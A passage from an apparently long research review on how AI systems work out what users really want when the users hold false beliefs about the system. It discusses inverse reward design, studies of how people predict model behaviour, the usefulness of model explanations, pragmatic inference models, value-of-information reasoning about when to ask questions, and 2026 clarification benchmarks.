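They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and in the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. A robot using the method entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It also did better when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about lava, with one reading it as the target and the other as grass. It went to the target on which both agreed. In a more realistic version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each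 square, and it still learned to be careful when Alice's reward was a direct function of those numbers. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. The robot using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because Alice's reward was no longer a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. It had to find weights that would reproduce the behaviour she wanted, and also work out how uncertain to be about them.

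Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as unfamiliar bad ones, even a giant pot of gold. They also use a simple model of human error in which mistakes are independent of each other. A false belief about the robot is unlikely to produce independent mistakes, because someone who has mixed up the switches will get every related instruction wrong in the same direction.

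Sreedharan and Mechergui object that inverse reward design looks for one reward function to fit both the environment the person had in mind and the real one, and conclude that Theorem 1 rules such methods out because there may be no such function. That seems too strong, given the switch example. If the candidate rewards include outcomes as well as actions, then "press switch 1" and "reach the safe state" explain the person's choice equally well, because they produce the same behaviour in the environment the person had in mind. Inverse reward design would leave them tied, and a system that recognised the tie could ask the person which one they meant. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes almost nothing about the possible true rewards except that Bayesian inference over them is feasible, so the approach itself doesn't exclude rewards for outcomes.

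The objection is right when the candidates are too limited, as with the caretaker who can reward only one room at a time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves don't expect their method to do well unless the candidates include something close to the true reward.

### Asking about particular states

Both versions of Mechergui and Sreedharan's theory include a method for finding out what the person wants by asking them. In the version for goals, the person supplies a plan along with the request. For the tea, the plan is to fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can't follow the plan, but it can work out the state the plan would have produced if the person's beliefs were true. That state contains everything the person wants, along with some facts they don't care about, such as where the ladder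 ends up.

If the robot can reach the whole imagined state by its own means, it does so without asking. Otherwise it has to find out which facts matter. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that a general question such as "is that all you need?" is bound to fail, because people leave out what they can't imagine being otherwise, such as that tea should contain water. The robot instead asks about single facts, prioritizing those that would explain why the person's plan was longer than the stated goal required. For example, someone who sends a robot up a ladder when there are tea leaves within reach probably wants something from the top.

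In the tea example, the method asked an average of 4.2 questions out of a possible 8. It was also tested on 25 standard planning problems, with human models made by deleting some of the conditions and effects of actions. In 13 of them, the robot needed no questions because it could reach the whole imagined state. In block-stacking problems, where that state contained few facts, the method saved very few questions, and in one case it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7.

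The method for rewards requires the person's reward function and their domain Dᴴ, but no plan from them. It assumes that the person wants the robot to visit some states and never visit others.

1. In Dᴴ, consider all the policies that are optimal for the stated reward. List the states that every one of them visits, and the states that none of them visits. Since the person accepted the reward, every state they want visited must be on the "visit" list and every state they want avoided must be on the "avoid" list. Both lists will usually contain extra states that the person doesn't care about.
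2. In Dᴿ, look for a policy that visits everything on the "visit" list and nothing on the "avoid" list. If there is one, follow it.
3. If there isn't, find the policy that comes closest, and ask about the states where it falls short. "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?"
4. Make each "yes" a fixed requirement and drop a state from the list after a "no". Then return to step 2, and stop when a policy exists, when the fixed requirements can't all hold together, or when there is nothing left to ask.

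Linear programming, a standard way of maximising a quantity under constraints, does the searching. (As printed, the constraint on states to visit only requires a frequency of at least zero, which every policy satisfies. For the method to work as described, the threshold has to be slightly above zero.)

Assuming that the person wants the robot in states with high rewards and out of those with low ones would be simpler but unreliable, because people often put rewards along a route as hints and leave out states that they think are certain or impossible. Someone who never imagines a robot jumping onto the table won't penalise it for doing so. In step 1 the table still goes on the "avoid" list, because no behaviour the person imagined includes it. The method can therefore find a requirement that the person would not have thought to mention.

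Applied to the switches, it leads the robot to press switch 2 even though the person rewarded switch 1. The person rewards switch 1 because they believe it leads to the safe state. In their domain, every optimal policy reaches the safe state and none reaches the unsafe one. In the real domain, pressing switch 2 reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one, so the robot presses it without asking and does what the person meant.

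It can do this only because the method assumes that the person cares about states, not about which switch the robot presses. The method also relies on having the right Dᴴ. Suppose the person knows that switch 2 is safe and rewards it, but the robot's model of the person has the switches reversed. The robot will infer that the person wants the unsafe state and press switch 1, causing the accident that the person's correct instruction was meant to prevent.

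### How well it does on benchmarks

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested the method on five kinds of small grid map, with four sizes of each and five random variations of each size. In every case, the person was wrong about something. The table gives average results for the largest maps. The last column shows how many of the person's requirements a simplified form of inverse reward design violated when it could not ask the person questions.

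| Task | What the person has wrong | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Violations without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know about a movable walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.25 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Has wrong information about the obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.75 | 135 | 6 |
| Four rooms | Thinks the robot can't use certain doors | 12 × 12 | 4.44 | 225 | 1 |
| Puddle | Misplaces some of the terrain | 11 × 11 | 2.44 | 133 | 1.3 |
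| Maze | Is wrong about which paths are open | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.42 |

The number of questions is small compared with the number of squares, and an older method based on questions failed to finish a single problem within 30 minutes. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative. To save computation, Sreedharan and Mechergui left out that method's inference over possible rewards, which is the part that makes a robot uncertain. They instead gave high rewards to everything on the "visit" list and negative ones to everything on the "avoid" list, and optimised the result. The last column is therefore better evidence of what happens when a robot doesn't ask than of how well Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' own method would have done.

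Their own method has no column for violations because it is guaranteed to avoid them. The guarantee assumes that the robot has the person's domain right and that the answers to its questions are correct. Both assumptions held by design in the experiments. The robot received Dᴴ, and a program answered its questions from the true list of requirements, so nobody had to decide whether they minded the robot crossing a particular square.

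### What the robot has to know already

The largest map had 144 squares and took almost four minutes. A chatbot with access to a bank account, a calendar and email has far too many possible states to list, and its developers have no exact description of what each action will do. Faster computers would help only so much, because Mechergui and Sreedharan proved that even for plain goals, deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is at least as hard as planning.

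The person in these experiments also works out exactly what an optimal robot would do in the world they imagine. Sreedharan and Mechergui describe a version for people who plan less well, in which the "visit" list contains every state that at least one plausible policy visits, and the "avoid" list every state that at least one avoids. A state that some policies visit and others avoid appears on both lists. The robot can't both visit and avoid it, so it has to ask, and the number of questions is likely to grow quickly.

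A less obvious limit is that the person and the robot must share a set of states. Sreedharan and Mechergui relax this slightly by letting several of the robot's states correspond to one of the person's, as they would if the person had a simplified picture of the task. But suppose the customer's picture contains only "rent paid" and "rent not paid". The expectation set then can't distinguish paying by card from paying by overdrawing the account, because the customer's picture has no separate states for them, even though the customer would object to the overdraft. The theory handles false beliefs about how to get from one state to another much better than distinctions the person never made.

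It also takes Dᴴ as given. Sreedharan and Mechergui point to other research on learning people's beliefs about a system and hope to relax the assumption later. Inverse reward design similarly requires knowing which environment the designer had in mind. A developer may have a record of the maps used in training, but a bank has no record of what each customer imagines its chatbot can do.

A system could try to guess what people want without first modelling their beliefs. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026), which shares a name with Sreedharan and Mechergui's framework, measures how well six language models do this. Users expressed 2.91 expectations each on average. The strongest model anticipated only around 40% of these expectations, even when it could make far more guesses than that average.

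## How well do people predict what a model will do?

People choose instructions based on what they expect the system to do with them. Someone who expected a chatbot to overdraw their account wouldn't tell it to "pay my rent". If a person's belief about the system is false, an instruction can fail even though they would still defend it. People also rely on their expectations when deciding whether to hand over a task at all, and they often have to judge a new task by what they have seen the system do on others. A customer who has watched the chatbot find an old transaction may trust it with the rent, while one who has seen it add up a bill wrongly may not.

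### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made an early large-scale measurement of how people predict what a model will do. They measured what they call the human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f), which is the probability a person gives to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how it answered a different question, x′.

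In an online survey, participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples. Its questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs. To find pairs that did, the researchers repeatedly trained BERT, a small language model, on the answers collected so far and used it to choose later questions. They then used BERT to model the generalisation function. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right was correct 60% of the time, so people's generalisations follow a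 pattern that depends on the content of the questions. BERT's estimates also suggest that people revise their beliefs more readily after a wrong answer than after a right one.

These beliefs matter when comparing models, because people don't give every model the same questions. Suppose one model can do arithmetic and nothing else, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who correctly sizes up the first model gives it only arithmetic and never gets a wrong answer. A user who decides that the second is good at mathematics gives it all three subjects and gets some wrong answers. The second model is at least as good on every question, yet does worse on the questions it receives. In symbols, its performance in use is

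Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

where t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and h is the share of use that goes to question x. An ordinary benchmark fixes h in advance, but here it depends on what people believe about f.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight models for this effect. They scored each answer as yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b), where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is BERT's estimate of a person's confidence that it would be right. A higher α gives more weight to doubting wrong answers. It corresponds to a more cautious user, who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α). At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. At 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392.

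The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 worked out which position one footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical question about her teammate. People who saw the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

But the reversal at 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds. The gap between the best and worst models is just over a hundredth, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The researchers also divide each score by the total weight of the model's answers, so at this threshold the score almost entirely reflects people's confidence about questions the model gets wrong. GPT-4 receives very little credit for getting fewer wrong. A user could be slightly more overconfident on the questions GPT-4 gets wrong and still encounter fewer wrong answers. The calculus example shows that a better model can do worse in use, but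 the scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

The confidence figures are also BERT's estimates for someone who has seen a single answer. The models studied date from around 2023. People have since had years of experience with chatbots, and newer models presumably fail on different questions. Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating the survey over time, because people may generalise differently as they learn more about the models.

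### How able do people think an AI system is?

Psychologists have a method for separating how good someone is at a test from how hard the test is. Item response theory treats a score as the result of ability minus difficulty, plus some noise, and estimates both from many people's scores. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, applied it to what people believe about somebody else's performance. If person i estimates another agent's score on question set j, the model is

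estimated score = f(aᵢ − dⱼ),

where aᵢ is the ability that person i attributes to the agent, dⱼ is how hard they think the set is for it, and f turns the difference into a whole number of correct answers, with some randomness. Working backwards from many such estimates reveals the ability and difficulty people have in mind, without asking them to describe either.

In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had chosen AI systems that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, but participants who received no feedback put the AI system's score an average of 3 points above their own, and another person's score 0.8 points above.

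Participants also expected an AI system that did well on one topic to do well on others. They did expect its ability to vary by topic, since a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than one with a single general ability. But their estimates for the four topics were much more strongly correlated for AI systems than for people, although the real correlations were similar. This is compatible with the finding that most single answers change nobody's mind about other questions, because a score out of 12 is stronger evidence than one answer, and four trivia topics have more in common than two questions drawn at random from 79 tasks.

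Two-thirds of the participants saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets, then changed slowly. After all 16 sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people. Their estimates for particular topics also stayed too close to the system's overall average. They therefore underestimated how good the system was at its best topic and how bad it was at its worst, which is the most useful information for deciding which tasks to delegate.

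People seem to have less basis for predicting how well an AI system will do than how well another person will. Those who thought they had done badly on a set of trivia questions lowered their estimates for another person, but hardly did so for an AI system. That may be sensible, since a question that is hard for a person need not be hard for a language model, but it means people lose their own performance as a convenient starting point. Kelly and colleagues studied only trivia, with language models much weaker than today's, so the size of the overestimate may have changed considerably.

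### When people can work out the rule

It seems natural to expect simple systems to be easier to predict than complicated ones. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, argue that complexity matters less than whether the behaviour fits an idea people already have. Most people could guess how a language model would separate posts about politics from other posts, without knowing anything about its internal workings. According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three conditions:

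- Available: the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Ranking posts by likes passes, but ranking them by how often they use words like "I" and "me" does not.
- Compact: people can hold it in mind as one idea. A rule that favours good writing or bad writing, depending on how many likes a post has, fails.
- Aligned: the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. Adding random noise to the number of likes makes a ranking fail. (This is much narrower than alignment with a person's intentions.)

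Each of 1,250 participants was assigned one of 25 algorithms for ranking a social media feed. Participants saw political posts in the order their algorithm had ranked them, with no explanation. They practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher, and were told whether they were right. They then made predictions about new pairs without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

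Accuracy averaged 85% for the five algorithms that met every condition and 54% for the rest. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the others was 61.6%. Three of the five used complicated machine-learning models, including one that ranked posts by how factual GPT-4o rated their presentation, yet almost everyone failed to predict an algorithm that simply counted first-person pronouns.

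Participants also described the rule they thought the algorithm followed. Those whose description completely matched the actual rule predicted 97.5% of the rankings correctly, and those with a close match predicted 90%. People who had worked out the rule could therefore apply it easily, but only 133 people gave a close or complete match. Of these, 125 had been assigned to one of the five predictable algorithms. The paper reports this as 61% of that group, but with about 50 people per algorithm, 125 is closer to half. Only 8 of the people assigned to the other 20 algorithms gave a close or complete match, which is less than 1%.

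Some people predicted an algorithm's rankings well despite misunderstanding its rule. When the algorithm ranked posts only by likes, many thought it also considered replies, retweets and views. They still did well because ranking the posts used for the comparison by any of these measures gave the same order. Another participant simply put the shorter post first and was right 87% of the time, although the algorithm actually used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Overall, only 8% of participants reached at least 80% accuracy with little or no understanding of the real rule. People who had the rule completely wrong averaged 55%.

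A wrong belief about how a system works is a poor basis for an instruction, even if it predicts the system's behavior well. Someone who believes that retweets drive the ranking can predict an ordinary feed, but they may collect retweets for their own post without making it rise. Features that correlate with the real cause are enough to predict a system, but changing what it does usually requires acting on the cause itself, or at least on a feature that still correlates with it after the change.

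Part of the theory is true almost by definition, since someone who has identified the right idea and applies it as the algorithm does will predict the algorithm's behaviour. The more informative findings are that complicated internals didn't stop people from predicting an algorithm, and that people seldom discovered an unfamiliar rule even when it was simple. The test was also quite favourable to participants, because it used posts from opposite ends of the ranking and algorithms chosen as clear examples of passing or failing. The researchers didn't test algorithms that adapt to each user, though they suggest that "it picks what I like" could be enough to predict one.

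The same reasoning might apply to an assistant that reliably did what its user meant. The user would already know what they meant, so they could predict the outcome, though not necessarily every step towards it. An assistant that only sometimes did what its user meant would be harder to predict, because the user would also need to know when it fails. Feed-ranking experiments cannot show whether people can learn this about a system that accepts almost any request.

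### Do explanations help?

If people can't find the rule for themselves, a model's explanation of how it reached its answer could help. Counterfactual simulatability is one way to test this. A person sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. If the explanation is useful, people should predict better with it than without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from forward simulation, in which the person predicts the model's output for the input that the explanation is about.

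Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested 28 people on yes/no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Participants predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or around 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that increase may come from considering the same question twice, and the study is too small to support strong conclusions about a two-point difference in accuracy. Still, confidence rising this much more than accuracy is a bad sign for anyone deciding what to delegate.

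The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned, people didn't know how to apply the explanation. Sometimes a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

Language models gained far more from the same kind of explanation than people did. Hong and Roth used two models as judges, and explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. But on the questions people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, which is not far above chance for yes/no answers. An explanation that helps another model may therefore not help a person much.

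This limits what larger studies can tell us about human expectations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but used five other language models to make the predictions. Most of the tasks were decisions about a described person, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and the changed versions differed in at most two details. Their measure is

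(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the explanation has supplied 6 of the 30 points available, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 36.5%. A model's own explanation also helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, so there seems to be some information in it that an outsider couldn't supply.

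Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors into a wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved, although anyone relying on the stated principle would have expected it to drive on again.

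Explanations seem less useful for open-ended requests, which are closer to how people use chatbots. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on such requests and found that ordinary explanations from two models didn't help other models predict what those two would do. Training the two models to explain themselves better produced confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which helped weaker predictors but misled stronger ones. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped with predicting news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions. They think the test may suit tasks that require a skill better than tasks that depend on knowledge. Knowing how a model summarises one article gives some idea of how it will summarise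 another, but its reasons for one medical suggestion may reveal little about what it knows of another illness.

### What counts as a mental model?

Researchers disagree about how to study the expectations behind these predictions. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a September 2026 proposal for a 2027 workshop, object that studies use very different methods but describe their results in the same terms. Some researchers interview people or ask them to think aloud, others test their predictions, and others have them draw the system or sort cards. Each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. Researchers also use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory", which means a person's informal and often incomplete beliefs about how a system works.

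The choice of method can change the conclusion. In *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024) gave 69 people with no background in AI one of two versions of a program that explained an AI player's moves in a game similar to noughts and crosses. People who used the redesigned version better understood the concepts behind the AI player's behaviour, but they were no better at predicting its next move, and the redesign appears to have made them worse. The redesign would have looked like a success if the study had measured only understanding, and might have looked like a failure if it had measured only prediction. In the feed experiment, by contrast, people predicted well but described the wrong rule.

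Which measure is right depends on the purpose. A customer who just wants to know whether the rent will go out on time only needs to predict that case correctly, by whatever means. A customer writing a standing instruction for the next five years needs to know something closer to the real rule, because the instruction will apply in circumstances they haven't observed. The studies of trivia scores, feed rankings and yes/no answers mostly measure how well people predict particular cases, over a session lasting minutes or hours.

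The second kind matters more when systems act on a user's behalf. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git what to leave out. The programmer could go on believing this for months if the agent never needed one of those files. When it does need one, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to another company.

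## How does a model get from the words to the meaning, and when should it ask?

A customer who says "pay my rent" relies on the chatbot to work out the rest. People often rely on each other in the same way, and philosophers and linguists can explain fairly well how this works. Much of their explanation also applies to machines, as does the usual cause of failure, which is that the speaker and the hearer take different things for granted.

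### What a hearer adds to the words

The philosopher Paul Grice set out the best-known version in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). In one of his examples, a driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open or sells petrol, but the driver will assume both, because otherwise the reply would be pointless. Grice used the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys in this way without literally saying it.

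Hearers can work out implicatures because they assume the speaker is cooperating. Grice described cooperation with four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation), and be clear and brief (manner). If the literal words seem to break a maxim, the hearer looks for something the speaker could have had in mind that would make the remark cooperative. The speaker knows the hearer can do this and says nothing to prevent it. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding that the garage may be closed.

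Grice thought the same principles applied to practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. This makes his account useful for systems that act as well as talk.

Grice's maxims explain why the customer didn't mention the card, because if the chatbot already knew, mentioning it would have been more than the exchange needed. A chatbot that assumes the customer is cooperative can therefore treat the omission as evidence that "pay my rent" means roughly "pay it the usual way", since someone who wanted an unusual payment would probably have said so. But this only works if the customer and the chatbot have the same idea of what is usual, and Grice's account gives no way to calculate how confident the chatbot should be when they might not.

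### Putting numbers on an omission

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned part of Grice's account into a probability model in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012). Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one object from a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and can use only one word. The speaker says "blue", which fits two of the objects. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, so the blue square is the better guess. Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object a speaker meant in simple scenes like this, and the bets closely matched the model's predictions.

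The commonly used version, the rational speech act model, has three steps. Here u is what the speaker says and m is a possible meaning.

1. The literal listener discards the meanings that the words rule out: L₀(m | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(m) · P(m). The term ⟦u⟧(m) is 1 if the words are true of m and 0 if they aren't, and P(m), the prior, is how likely m was before anyone spoke.
2. The speaker chooses words that would lead this listener to the right meaning without much effort: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(m | u) − C(u)]). C(u) is the cost of saying u. The rationality parameter, α, is 0 for someone who picks words at random and large for someone who nearly always picks the best ones.
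3. The pragmatic listener reasons back from the words to the meaning: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) · P(m).

The usual presentation uses the same prior in steps 1 and 3, which assumes that the speaker and listener take the same things for granted. For the rent customer, the priors need to be separate, with step 1 using the prior the customer attributes to the chatbot and step 3 using the chatbot's own.

In an invented example, a customer wants a chatbot to pay their rent, either "by card" or "from the current account". They can say "pay my rent", which fits both meanings and has an effort penalty of 0, or a full sentence that names the method and has a penalty of 1. The rationality parameter is 1. The customer assumes that the chatbot already gives "by card" a probability of 0.9.

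For a customer who means the card, the short request has a weight of 0.9 and the full sentence e⁻¹, or about 0.37, so they choose the short request with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.37) = 0.71. For a customer who means the current account, the short request has a weight of 0.1, so they choose it with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.37) = 0.21. A customer who means the card is thus more than three times as likely to use the short request as one who means the current account.

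What a chatbot should conclude depends on its own prior and on what it thinks the customer assumes:

| Chatbot | Own prior for "by card" | Prior it thinks the customer assumes | Belief in "by card" after "pay my rent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the customer's prior | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Has an even prior and thinks the customer shares it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Has an even prior but models the customer's assumption | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.77 |

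The request doesn't change the second chatbot's estimate, because that chatbot treats customers with either meaning as equally likely to use the short form. The third has no more information about how people pay their rent, but it does have information about what the customer takes for granted, which raises its estimate from 0.50 to 0.77. A system can therefore make partial use of a customer's belief about it even if the belief is false.

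These numbers also depend on how carefully people choose their words. If rationality is 3 instead of 1, the third chatbot's belief rises to 0.98, because a careful customer who wanted the current account would almost certainly have said so. Real customers are often hurried or distracted, so a chatbot that assumes they choose their words carefully will read too much into what they leave out.

A larger gap in the model is that somebody has to list the possible meanings first. It can compare the card with the current account, but it can't identify the payment date as something that matters. It also describes what a listener with certain beliefs should conclude, not what happens inside a language model.

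### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose a chatbot is 77% sure that a user wants to pay by card. It can pay by card now or ask first. Decision theorists compare these options by calculating the value of information, an idea Ronald Howard developed in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of a question is the average loss from acting now minus the average loss from acting after hearing the answer. The chatbot should ask if this value is greater than the loss caused by asking.

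Suppose a wrong payment costs the customer 30 and a question costs 2 in time and annoyance. If the customer always answers correctly, asking removes the whole risk. A chatbot that believes "by card" with probability p should ask if

30 × (1 − p) > 2,

which means whenever p is below about 0.93. The first chatbot risks an average loss of about 1 by acting, so it should pay by card without asking. The third risks 6.9 and should ask, as should the second, which risks 15.

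The first chatbot does well only if its prior is right. If customers who assume 0.9 in fact mean the card and the current account equally often, its belief should be 0.77, and it will make the wrong payment in 23% of cases without asking, because a rule for deciding when to ask can't help a system that is more certain than it should be.

Customers don't always know the answer either. If the third chatbot's customer sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise right, the question is still worth asking when they can answer in about three cases out of ten, because an unhelpful reply adds only the loss of 2 from asking. Wrong answers do more damage. If the customer names the wrong method one time in five and the chatbot follows the answer, the average loss from asking is 8 (6 from wrong payments plus 2 for the question), which is worse than the 6.9 from paying by card straight away.

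Sometimes a system can avoid the choice by acting in a way that is easy to undo. If the chatbot schedules the card payment for the end of the month and tells the customer, a mistake might mean a loss of only 5, for cancelling and rearranging the payment. The average loss falls to about 1.2, less than the loss from asking a question. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's advice to archive old emails instead of deleting them.

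### Ambiguous requests and underspecified ones

The arithmetic is the same for ambiguous and underspecified requests, but underspecification is harder to notice. "Pay with my card" is ambiguous if the user has two cards, and a chatbot with access to the account can find both. "Pay my rent" is underspecified, and nothing in it indicates that the date matters. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) studies underspecified requests rather than ambiguous ones, and points out that users may not know what information the model lacks.

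*QuestBench* covers reasoning problems in which one missing fact would settle the answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, extend this to several missing facts. They treat a problem as a set of known and unknown variables, with rules connecting them and a target to work out. The problem is underspecified if more than one value of the target is still possible. Its degree, k, is the smallest number of unknown variables you would have to learn to settle the target, whatever their values turned out to be. If the rent chatbot needs both the account and the date to choose a payment, k is 2.

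Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. In the logic problems, they asked models how many facts were missing. The models answered "none" only 0.6% of the time, so they nearly always detected that something was missing. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time, and when exactly two were missing, their answers were too low over four times as often as too high. They were worse at choosing which facts to ask for. No model chose the right set in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three, and telling the models how many facts they needed helped only a little. The same models solved the logic problems correctly when given the missing facts, so the difficulty was working out what to ask.

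A poor first question did little harm in the logic problems as long as the second was useful. For 12 of 14 models, conversations that recovered this way ended with enough information nearly as often (within 5 percentage points) as those that began with a useful question. A more common problem was that the models stopped asking too soon. A rent chatbot with this fault would ask which card to use, then pay immediately without asking about the date.

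These problems are much more clearly defined than ordinary requests. The rules determine exactly what is relevant, and in most of the problems the model picks its question from a fixed list. Asking a model how many facts are missing also strongly hints that some are. Success on these problems doesn't show that the model would notice missing facts during a task.

### What happens to requirements that nobody states

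Several benchmarks from 2026 test this in working agents. In Du, Li and Zhang's *EComAgentBench* (2026), an agent searches a catalogue of 3.7 million real Amazon products and has to recommend the one that meets a shopper's needs. The benchmark has 662 tasks, each with about ten requirements. Roughly 60% of the requirements are in the shopper's opening request. The rest are split equally between a profile that the agent has to look up and facts that a scripted shopper reveals only if the agent's question contains certain keywords. The instructions tell the agent to consult all three sources.

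The best of seven models, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 57.1% of tasks and the worst in 19.5%. Some requirements in the opening request are implicit, such as a micro-USB plug described as an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector". Average accuracy was 51.8% for tasks with zero or one implicit requirement, 36.1% for tasks with two and 27.2% for tasks with three or more. Accuracy didn't fall as the total number of requirements rose, so the number of things to remember is unlikely to explain the drop. But these are different tasks, and those with more implicit requirements may be harder in other ways.

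Almost every model read the shopper's profile, but evidently the models did not always act on the requirements in it. They met 43% to 73% of those requirements, compared with 69% to 88% of the ones in the opening request.

Asking early didn't seem to help models meet the requirements that were in the shopper's profile or that the shopper revealed only when asked. GPT-5.4 asked almost immediately in every task and averaged 3.8 questions, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.3. Yet GPT-5.4 met 70.9% of the requirements revealed only when asked, and Opus met 68.6%. Opus must have met most of these without hearing them. In one task, for example, the shopper reveals that the charger must connect by USB and have an average rating of at least 3.5 stars, and a charger chosen for other reasons could easily have both. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether questions help when a system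 couldn't meet the requirement by luck. It also compares different models rather than the same model with and without questions.

Agents can look for a hidden requirement without asking the user. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) study requests such as "where is Lin Wei?", which may come from someone who wants to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. Their system runs in a small simulated town. Before it answers, a language model lists what the user might want beyond the literal question and scores the gap between the two from 0 to 1. The score sets how many times the system may look up private facts, such as whether Lin Wei is busy.

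In 100 test questions, answers from this system scored 0.80 for covering the unstated need. An ordinary agent with the same tools scored 0.73, and a model that answered from the visible scene alone scored 0.22. The gain depended on worked examples in the prompt. In what appears to be the 25-question pilot, the gain was 0.163 with examples. Without them it was 0.035, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The examples didn't give away answers, since substituting ones that overlapped with the test changed little. The model seems to have learned from them how large a gap to report. Without them, it reported smaller gaps and looked things up for only half as many questions.

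The score was useful for deciding when to look things up, but it was a poor estimate of how much looking would help. The system gained least on the questions with the highest scores, partly because the ordinary agent already handled those well. A simpler version, which used the score to limit the number of lookups but tried the tools in a fixed order, did better than the full system. Human raters didn't clearly prefer the full system's answers to the ordinary agent's and found them less accurate. The full system's answers were nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues report that a larger share of their claims had no support in what the system had looked up. In the main tests, GPT-4o mini both wrote and scored the answers.

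*π-BENCH* (2026) tests assistants over a longer period. It has five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. Together the tasks contain 524 hidden requirements, such as a file-naming convention the user settled in an earlier session. The agent earns credit for meeting a requirement unprompted or asking a question aimed at it. Otherwise, the simulated user eventually has to volunteer the information. The agent's "proactivity" score is the share of requirements for which it earns credit. The benchmark scores the finished work separately.

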